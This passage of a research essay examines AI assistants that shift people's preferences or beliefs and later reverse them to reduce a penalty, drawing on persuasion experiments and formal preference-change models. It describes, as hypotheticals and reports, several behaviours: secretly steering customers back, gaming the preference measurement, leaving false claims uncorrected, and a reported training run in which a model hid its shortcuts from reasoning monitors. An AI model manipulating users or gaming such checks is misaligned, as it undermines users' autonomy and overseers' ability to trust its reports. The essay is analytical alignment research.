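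With the standard version of the same model, belief fell by 15.4 points after the correction and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant in that experiment began 49 per cent confident that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99 per cent after the misleading conversation and fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

These corrections may have worked better than the 1975 and 1980 debriefings because they rebutted each false claim, whereas the debriefings told participants only that their evidence was worthless. The researchers also measured belief right after the correction, so the figures do not show how long the effect lasted.

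Because of the overshoot, an agent penalized for distance from the original belief does best to stop correcting as soon as belief returns to its starting level. In the first experiment, returning to that level would have required only about 70 per cent of the fall in belief that the full correction produced, so the agent would have a reason to leave some of its own false claims uncorrected.

Besides changing belief in the chosen theory, the misleading conversations raised belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. They also increased trust in generative AI by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. Rebutting particular claims about chemtrails would not necessarily reverse the increase in trust or in belief in the other theories.

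The rise in trust matters because, across all four of their experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, by 5.4 points per standard deviation of trust. If people whose trust has been raised respond like people who already trusted AI that much, one such conversation would add a little under 2 points to the next shift. This effect is much weaker than the one in the shopping example, and it might not accumulate, because frequent users of AI were harder to move, by 4.2 points per standard deviation of use.

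### Choices after the truth comes out

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is one of the few studies that measure what people want by giving them something real to choose. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book to receive from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the titles for promotion. Among people using an ordinary search page with promoted titles near the top, 22.4 per cent chose a promoted book. When a chatbot was instructed to persuade them, 61.2 per cent chose one.

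Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, depending on the condition. The researchers then revealed which titles they had promoted and offered the choice again. Among people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, roughly a seventh of its earlier level. Among those who had used the search page, it fell by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points.

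This study comes closest to testing whether disclosure restores a preference, and it suggests that disclosure restores little. But participants could not swap their book for the one they would otherwise have picked, and some had chosen a book that nobody promoted. Nobody tried to argue them out of their choice either, whereas an assistant with an incentive to lower its penalty would probably try harder to restore the original preference.

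### How long the influence lasts

Whether an agent could reverse the effects of persuasion would matter less if they soon faded on their own, and effects on attitudes do fade considerably. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political questions with a language model for about nine minutes on average. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that an effect of 12.9 points on political attitudes had shrunk to 1.9 points after a median of ten months, about 15 per cent of the original. They could no longer detect an effect on charitable donations after about four and a half months.

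However, steering someone back is also persuasion, so its effect should fade too. Suppose a conversation shifts someone's attitude by 10 points, and 4 of those points remain after a month. The agent then uses a second conversation to return the attitude to its baseline. If both effects fade at the rates in these two studies, about 1.5 points of the original shift and 0.6 points of the correction will remain nine months later. The person will have drifted almost a point back in the direction of the original manipulation, because the original shift had lost its short-lived part before the correction, while the correction lost its own afterward. This calculation combines two separate experiments and assumes that the effects simply add up, so it predicts the direction of the drift more reliably than its size.

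Some other outcomes have lasted better, at least over short periods:

- **Moral judgments.** In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), with about fifty participants, a chatbot's influence was at least as strong after two weeks as it had been immediately after the conversation.
- **Intellectual humility.** *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an increase in this trait among 400 participants that had not detectably faded after 14 days.
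- **Beliefs.** *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations held in the days after two attacks on American political figures. One to two months later, some analyses but not others found that participants also believed less in different conspiracy theories.

Changes in behaviour may last even longer. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) followed patients who had used a health chatbot before seeing a doctor. The chatbot still affected diagnostic testing at visits three to six months later, although the link to it had expired after the first visit. The researchers suggest that patients may have kept consulting other AI tools, or that one exposure may have lastingly changed the preferences and requests they brought to later appointments. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

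Changes in choices and attitudes may also fade at different rates. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), which measured participants' product choices and environmental attitudes, points out that a conversation about packaging could affect the same choice months later without having as lasting an effect on broader beliefs. So someone whose surveyed attitudes have returned to baseline may still shop differently than before.

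### Effects on what people believe

Some researchers count changes in belief themselves among the effects an agent should avoid. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) define an epistemic effect as a change that an agent's actions cause in what others know or believe. It is a side effect if the agent's objective does not explicitly specify it. Standard reward functions depend on the state of the environment and do not include beliefs.

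Their definition covers cases in which a belief does not change. If someone secretly eats the cake in your fridge, you still believe you will have it after dinner, but your belief is now false. A penalty on the distance between your beliefs and a baseline would be zero. Restoring a belief can also leave a person with a false one. Suppose an assistant cancels a customer's standing order for milk and tells them so, then lowers a penalty on changed beliefs by letting them think the order is still running. The belief has returned to its old value, but it is now false, and the customer will run out of milk.

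Klassen and colleagues' own method does not compare beliefs with a baseline. A robot acts first and a human acts afterwards, seeing only part of the environment. At the end of its task the robot receives an extra reward proportional to

E[V(h, s)]

where s is the state in which the robot leaves the environment, h is what the human has observed, and V is how well the human can then expect to do. The human acts on h, so a false belief can lower V even if the environment itself is in good order.

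The researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot took dishes and utensils from two different cupboards to cook a meal. Without the extra reward, it saved time by putting everything away in one cupboard. A human who then wanted the dishes lost 7 points searching for them, and one who would check only a single cupboard never finished the task. With the extra reward, the robot put each item back where the human expected it, though it lost 4 points by doing so. It also took a longer route around a wet-floor sign that it would otherwise have knocked over, so the human avoided a fall worth −10 points.

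Returning the dishes is useful offsetting, and it works because the human's expectations have stayed the same. The method is harder to apply when the agent has changed the person, because it scores outcomes by the human's own rewards. The researchers wrote those rewards by hand and kept them fixed, so the method does not specify which rewards to use if the agent alters what the human wants. They also point out that it cannot directly penalize a false belief. The customer's distrust of cheaper products would count only if it led to purchases that served the customer worse.

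### Restoring the measurement

In a talk also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith (2023) argued that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect another person's beliefs. Designers cannot inspect preferences either, so they can penalize an agent only for the gap between an estimate of u and an estimate of the baseline. The agent may find it easier to change the estimate of u than to change the person.

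Suppose the designers ask the shopping customer every week how much they like the expensive brand. The assistant discovers that showing the customer last month's grocery bill just before the question lowers the answer by 2 points, though not the customer's spending. The reminder takes e = 0.2 points of effort. Under the running charge with a weight of 10, holding the shift for ten weeks used to lose the assistant 170 points. Now it earns 10 × (3 − 0.2) = 28. The assistant profits whenever

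g > e

whatever the weight of the penalty.

A different measure would help only if it moved with the first, but there is evidence that what people report and what they do can change separately. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. In its second study, how much people said they had learned predicted attitude change closely (correlation 0.85) but did not predict changes in behaviour. Penalizing an assistant for changing stated attitudes could therefore leave its effect on behaviour untouched, and the reverse is equally possible.

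A case from the training of a language model illustrates the general problem, but it is an analogy and not evidence about people. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

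Vincent Cheng quoted further details on LessWrong (2026) from Google's accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Features of the answers associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common during the run, so the model was not cheating less, even though it mentioned cheating less. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

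Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Designers of a preference penalty cannot copy that policy completely, since they have to penalize something. But they could keep some measures out of the penalty and use them only as checks. For the shopping customer, these might include their opinion of cheaper products, their trust in the assistant, and what they buy from another shop several months later.

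## Judging a reversal when the person's standards change along the way

Suppose an assistant manipulates a customer and then fully restores their earlier tastes, beliefs and trust. The customer would have judged the weeks in between differently before the manipulation than during it, so whether those weeks were good or bad for them still depends on which judgment counts.

### Ratings that change with the person

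Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a formal model for such cases, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single fixed reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how they rate events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the world and the person, with probability

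P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R(s, a; θ), so two versions of the same person can rate the same event differently, and each can rate what happens to the other. While Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, he would not want an AI to show him any, even if he became a believer. But if he were a believer, he would want to keep seeing them even if he lost his belief. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous because no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

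A simpler model could treat θ as part of the state and keep one reward function. They argue that this either leaves open which of the person's standards to judge by, or always uses the person's rating at the time without justifying that choice.

### Four weeks and two sets of ratings

In a small version of the shopping example, the customer is either ordinary or brand-loving. Each week the assistant can do nothing, promote the expensive brand or steer the customer back. Promotion makes the customer brand-loving from the following week, steering them back makes them ordinary again, and doing nothing leaves them unchanged. The points are now the customer's own ratings, not the assistant's earnings.

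| Action | Ordinary customer's rating | Brand-loving customer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Promote the brand | −4 | 6 |
| Steer the customer back | −1 | −2 |

In the reversal, the assistant promotes the brand for three weeks and steers the customer back in the fourth. The customer is ordinary in week one, brand-loving in weeks two to four, and ordinary again at the end.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each a rule for deciding which policies count as best. Four of them add up ratings over an episode of H steps and differ in whose ratings they use:

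- Initial preferences: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀)
- Final preferences: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ_H)
- Momentary preferences: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)
- Natural-shift preferences: Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the agent does nothing) · R(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

A stricter rule, unambiguous desirability, permits a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. The table applies all five rules to three plans, assuming the customer would have stayed ordinary without the assistant.

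| Rule | Leave alone | Shift and restore | Shift and stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 0 | −13 | −16 |
| Final preferences | 0 | −13 | 24 |
| Momentary preferences | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| Natural-shift preferences | 0 | −13 | −16 |
| Unambiguous desirability | Permitted | Rejected | Rejected |

The initial and final rules give the reversal the same total, −4 − 4 − 4 − 1 = −13, because both use an ordinary customer's ratings. The restored customer's judgment is therefore not an independent check on the original customer's.

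Momentary scoring gives the episode −4 + 6 + 6 − 2 = 6, so it counts as worthwhile even though the customer would reject it both beforehand and afterwards. Leaving the customer shifted scores even higher, at 14. If the designers added an end-state penalty of more than 8 points for a lasting shift, the reversal would score highest of the three plans. Carroll and colleagues consider momentary scoring the closest match to recommenders that learn to maximize clicks over time, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

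The momentary total is also valid only if both versions of the customer use the same scale. If the brand-loving customer's ratings were all a third as large, the total would be about −0.7 and the rule would reject the reversal, even though neither version would have changed their mind about which action is best.

Designers could instead give each version of the customer a weight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes how hard it is to decide what weight a person's past, present and future selves should get. Weighting each version by how long it lasts favours the manipulator, because a longer manipulation gives the manipulated version more weight. The ordinary customer scores the whole reversal at −13 and the brand-loving one scores it at 16. The customer is brand-loving for three of the four weeks, so the weighted average is 8.75.

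Natural-shift scoring depends on what would probably have happened anyway. Suppose that, without the assistant, a passing fashion would have made the customer brand-loving in weeks two and three with probability q. The reversal then scores 20q − 13, which is positive when q is above 0.65. In that case the rule would approve the promotion, even though the fashion might never have reached this customer.

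### When the agent can choose the judge

Momentary scoring can favour a reversal that every version of the person rejects. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the original person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced person rates them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points, but the influenced person rates each action 20 points higher. Inaction returns the person to their original state at the next step. Over four steps, constant inaction scores 20. The highest-scoring plan is to influence the person for three steps and then stop, which scores 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65 and leaves them as they were at the start.

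Final scoring can also produce a reversal without any penalty. In the shopping example, it favours leaving the customer shifted, because the brand-loving customer then does the judging. But Derek longs to be a poet and hates the life once he has it, so the agent scores higher if he is not a poet when he judges. In Carroll and colleagues' list of optimal policies, an assistant that uses final scoring pushes him into poetry at every step except the last, when it does nothing. Derek then goes back to wanting to be a poet and approves of his time as one, even though he was miserable during it.

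Carroll and colleagues liken the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback to final scoring, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint called reflective endorsement, which limits how dissatisfied a person may be with an episode when they look back on it with their final preferences. On its own, it would allow the plan for Derek and would let the shopping assistant leave its customer's preferences shifted. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could measure endorsement over a longer window instead. In the shopping example, a window covering the last three weeks would contain almost nothing but the manipulated customer's opinions.

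### A veto for every version of the person

The reversal fails unambiguous desirability because the ordinary customer scores it below inaction, and the brand-loving customer's enthusiasm cannot make up for that. The rule doesn't need a common scale, since it only compares scores from the same reward function.

The rule's weakness is that it permits very little. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer could nudge her to work out. She does not want the nudge while she is tired, but once she is energized, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Because tired Diana objects, the rule permits only inaction, as it does for Bob. Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend inaction often in practice.

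It does allow some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to choose either one. Every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so it allows persuasion in either direction.

The rule can also forbid the assistant from undoing its own mistake. Suppose the assistant has mistakenly made the customer brand-loving and could steer them back. The brand-loving customer rates this at −2, worse than doing nothing. The ordinary customer rates it at −1, because the ratings cover only what the assistant does and not the benefit of getting one's old tastes back. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function in their model cannot directly rate a change from one set of preferences to another.

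Even if the ordinary customer gave 5 extra points for being restored, the brand-loving customer's veto would block the repair. The designers could ignore any version of a person that exists only because of the AI, but then they would have to ignore the energized Diana, whose judgement many people would trust more than the tired Diana's.

### Three ways to undo an influence

When an assistant has already shifted someone's preferences, undoing the shift may be right, as it may be with the open door. But with a person, the method matters as well as the result. Suppose flattering reviews have raised the customer's liking for the brand from 5 to 7, partly by convincing them that its food is fresher than it is.

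The assistant could correct the false belief by saying that the food is no fresher and showing the evidence. With accurate information, the customer's liking might settle at 6 rather than 5, because they have found that they enjoy the brand's soup. An assistant concerned with repair would stop there, but a penalty measured from 5 would give it a reason to go on and put the customer off the soup.

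Kanwal and Tran's constraint on factual beliefs applies to this kind of correction but not to moral disagreements. Accurate beliefs can also lead people away from their old preferences. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences.

A correction cannot help if the assistant said nothing false, for example if it made the brand appealing by showing accurate photographs very frequently. The assistant could still disclose what it did, show the products it had left out, and let the customer decide whether to do anything about their new taste.

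The reversal is hard to judge because the customer now decides as someone who loves the brand. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget those instructions and order fast food. In one version, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, and she ends up truly content. If it disclosed this and asked whether she wanted her worries back, she might well say no, even though her earlier self would have been horrified.

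The assistant's remaining option is to steer the customer back without telling them, perhaps by showing only critical reviews until their liking returns to 5. The brand-loving customer doesn't have to agree to this. But it leaves them unaware that anything happened, and the debriefing experiments suggest it may not reverse everything that changed.

### The case against secret restoration

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes manipulation as influence that typically bypasses a person's rational capacities. Such influence fails to respect the person's autonomy and may also harm them. On this account, a secret restoration can be wrong even if it benefits the customer. Showing only critical reviews bypasses the customer's judgement just as showing only flattering ones does.

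Even if the customer's liking returns to its original level, its history is also different. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that hidden influences interfere with autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. In week one, the customer's liking of 5 came from their own experience of the food. After the restoration, it comes from reviews that the assistant selected, and the customer doesn't know this. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) quotes Susser and colleagues' related observation that people who learn of a manipulation feel played. A customer who learned the whole story would probably feel played by both the original change and its reversal.

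The best reply is that the old preference was the customer's own, and the assistant is only giving it back. This is a good defence of wanting to restore it, but not of doing so secretly. A thief who secretly returns stolen money does not steal a second time, but he can return it without influencing the owner, whereas the assistant has to influence the customer again.

Openness may not be enough either. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* treats secrecy as common in manipulation but not required for it. Ashton and Franklin go further and hold that someone can be manipulated while knowing about it and understanding how it works. For example, an assistant could tell the customer that it was about to frighten them out of their new taste, and then do so.

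### The case that secrecy limits harm

Suppose a health chatbot has mistakenly convinced a user that their heart medication is poisonous, and the user plans to stop taking it tonight. If the chatbot admits its mistake, the user may stop trusting anything it says, including the correction. Gently steering the conversation back towards the medication might work better. The user may also be the wrong person to ask for permission to do this, just as Bob would be the wrong person to ask about conspiracy theories once he believes them.

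This is a serious argument when the harm is grave and close. The best reply is that it would cover far more than emergencies. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* warns of a more insidious kind of manipulation, in which a model pushes people towards what it predicts will be good for them in the long run. The chatbot would also be relying on the same judgement that had just failed. It could often limit the harm without secretly influencing the user's beliefs, for example by urging them to call a pharmacist before changing anything. The shopping assistant could hold an order or extend the time for returns. If nothing else would work in time, the emergency justifies telling the user later, but not keeping the secret permanently.

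Letting an agent secretly restore people's preferences also affects what it does beforehand. Under the running charge, the assistant earned 9 points by shifting the customer's preferences, getting a 30-point signature and steering them back. If it had to disclose the shift, and the customer could then cancel the contract, the plan would lose 21 points. A duty to disclose could discourage an assistant from admitting honest mistakes, so the designers would do best to take back what it gained from the shift and add no penalty for the admission.

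### Preferences about being changed

Both arguments depend on what the person would want done to their own preferences. Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference about one's own preferences. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have, such as wishing one did not enjoy gambling. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. For example, the customer might be glad to like the brand but still object to an assistant that hid the alternatives.

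Adding such preferences to the four-week example changes some of the verdicts. Suppose both versions of the customer subtract 5 points each time the assistant secretly changes their preferences. The reversal involves two secret changes, so its momentary score falls from 6 to −4 and the rule now rejects it. Leaving the customer shifted involves only one secret change, so its score falls from 14 to 9 and the rule still accepts it. The rule would reject that plan too only if the penalty for each secret change were more than 14 points.

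Meta-preferences could also help when the standards a person uses to judge a change in their preferences have shifted too. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. Alice's assistant could therefore ask whether she still wants to care about her health, as well as whether she is satisfied.

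Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask before it shows a user something likely to change them, much as film classifications warn viewers before they watch. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If a recommender infers that someone has developed a taste for 1970s musicals, the user can confirm this or tell it to treat the evidence as an anomaly. But a system that has to respect users' meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences) has an incentive to change those too, and Ashton and Franklin leave open how easily it could.

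Meta-preferences do not always settle how to judge a reversal, either. Someone with a guilty pleasure dislikes having it but may not want to lose it. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A customer who is mildly embarrassed by an expensive taste they greatly enjoy has not asked anyone to remove it.

The old preference may also not be worth restoring. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what is available to them, sometimes under oppression. Suppose a young woman has never wanted to go to university because her family always ruled it out. A careers app exaggerates what engineers earn, and she starts wanting to study engineering. The app should correct the salary figures. But a penalty measured from her old preferences would reward the app for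 talking her out of university altogether.

The paper's own proposal is to train assistants to meet society's standards for a good assistant, not simply to satisfy preferences. A good assistant lets people's values change through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting those values. By that standard, the app should leave the young woman free to keep her new ambition once she knows the real salaries.

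### What a penalty would need to know

In a hypothetical example, three customers' liking for a brand follows the same path. It starts at the baseline of 5, rises to 7, stays there for three weeks and then returns to 5.

| | Planned reversal | Repair | Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the liking rose | The assistant hid cheaper products to get a signature | A catalogue error hid cheaper products | The assistant suggested recipes that the customer enjoyed |
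| Would the customer, knowing this, want it undone? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the liking fell | The assistant showed only critical reviews | The assistant explained the error and showed the missing products | The assistant showed only critical reviews |
| What the assistant kept | The profit from the signature | Nothing | Its fee for the recipes |
| Running charge at a weight of 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

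The penalty is the same in all three cases. Distinguishing repair from the others would require information about each of the first four rows.

The designers can record what the assistant showed, hid and earned without knowing what the customer thinks. Comparing assistants that can steer customers back with ones that cannot would help to reveal planned reversals. Judging how the customer's liking fell is harder, because someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. For example, showing the missing products and showing only critical reviews both lower the liking by 2 points.

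The customer's informed wishes are the hardest to establish. The designers could ask people which changes they would want undone, and by what means, before the assistant can influence their answers. They could ask again after disclosing what happened, preferably through someone other than the assistant. If the two answers agree, the assistant has good grounds to follow them, whether that means repairing the shift or leaving it alone. If they disagree, as Alice's might, a penalty always based on the first answer could hold her to a wish she has sincerely outgrown. Always using the second answer would instead give the assistant a reason to change her mind before anyone asks her again.
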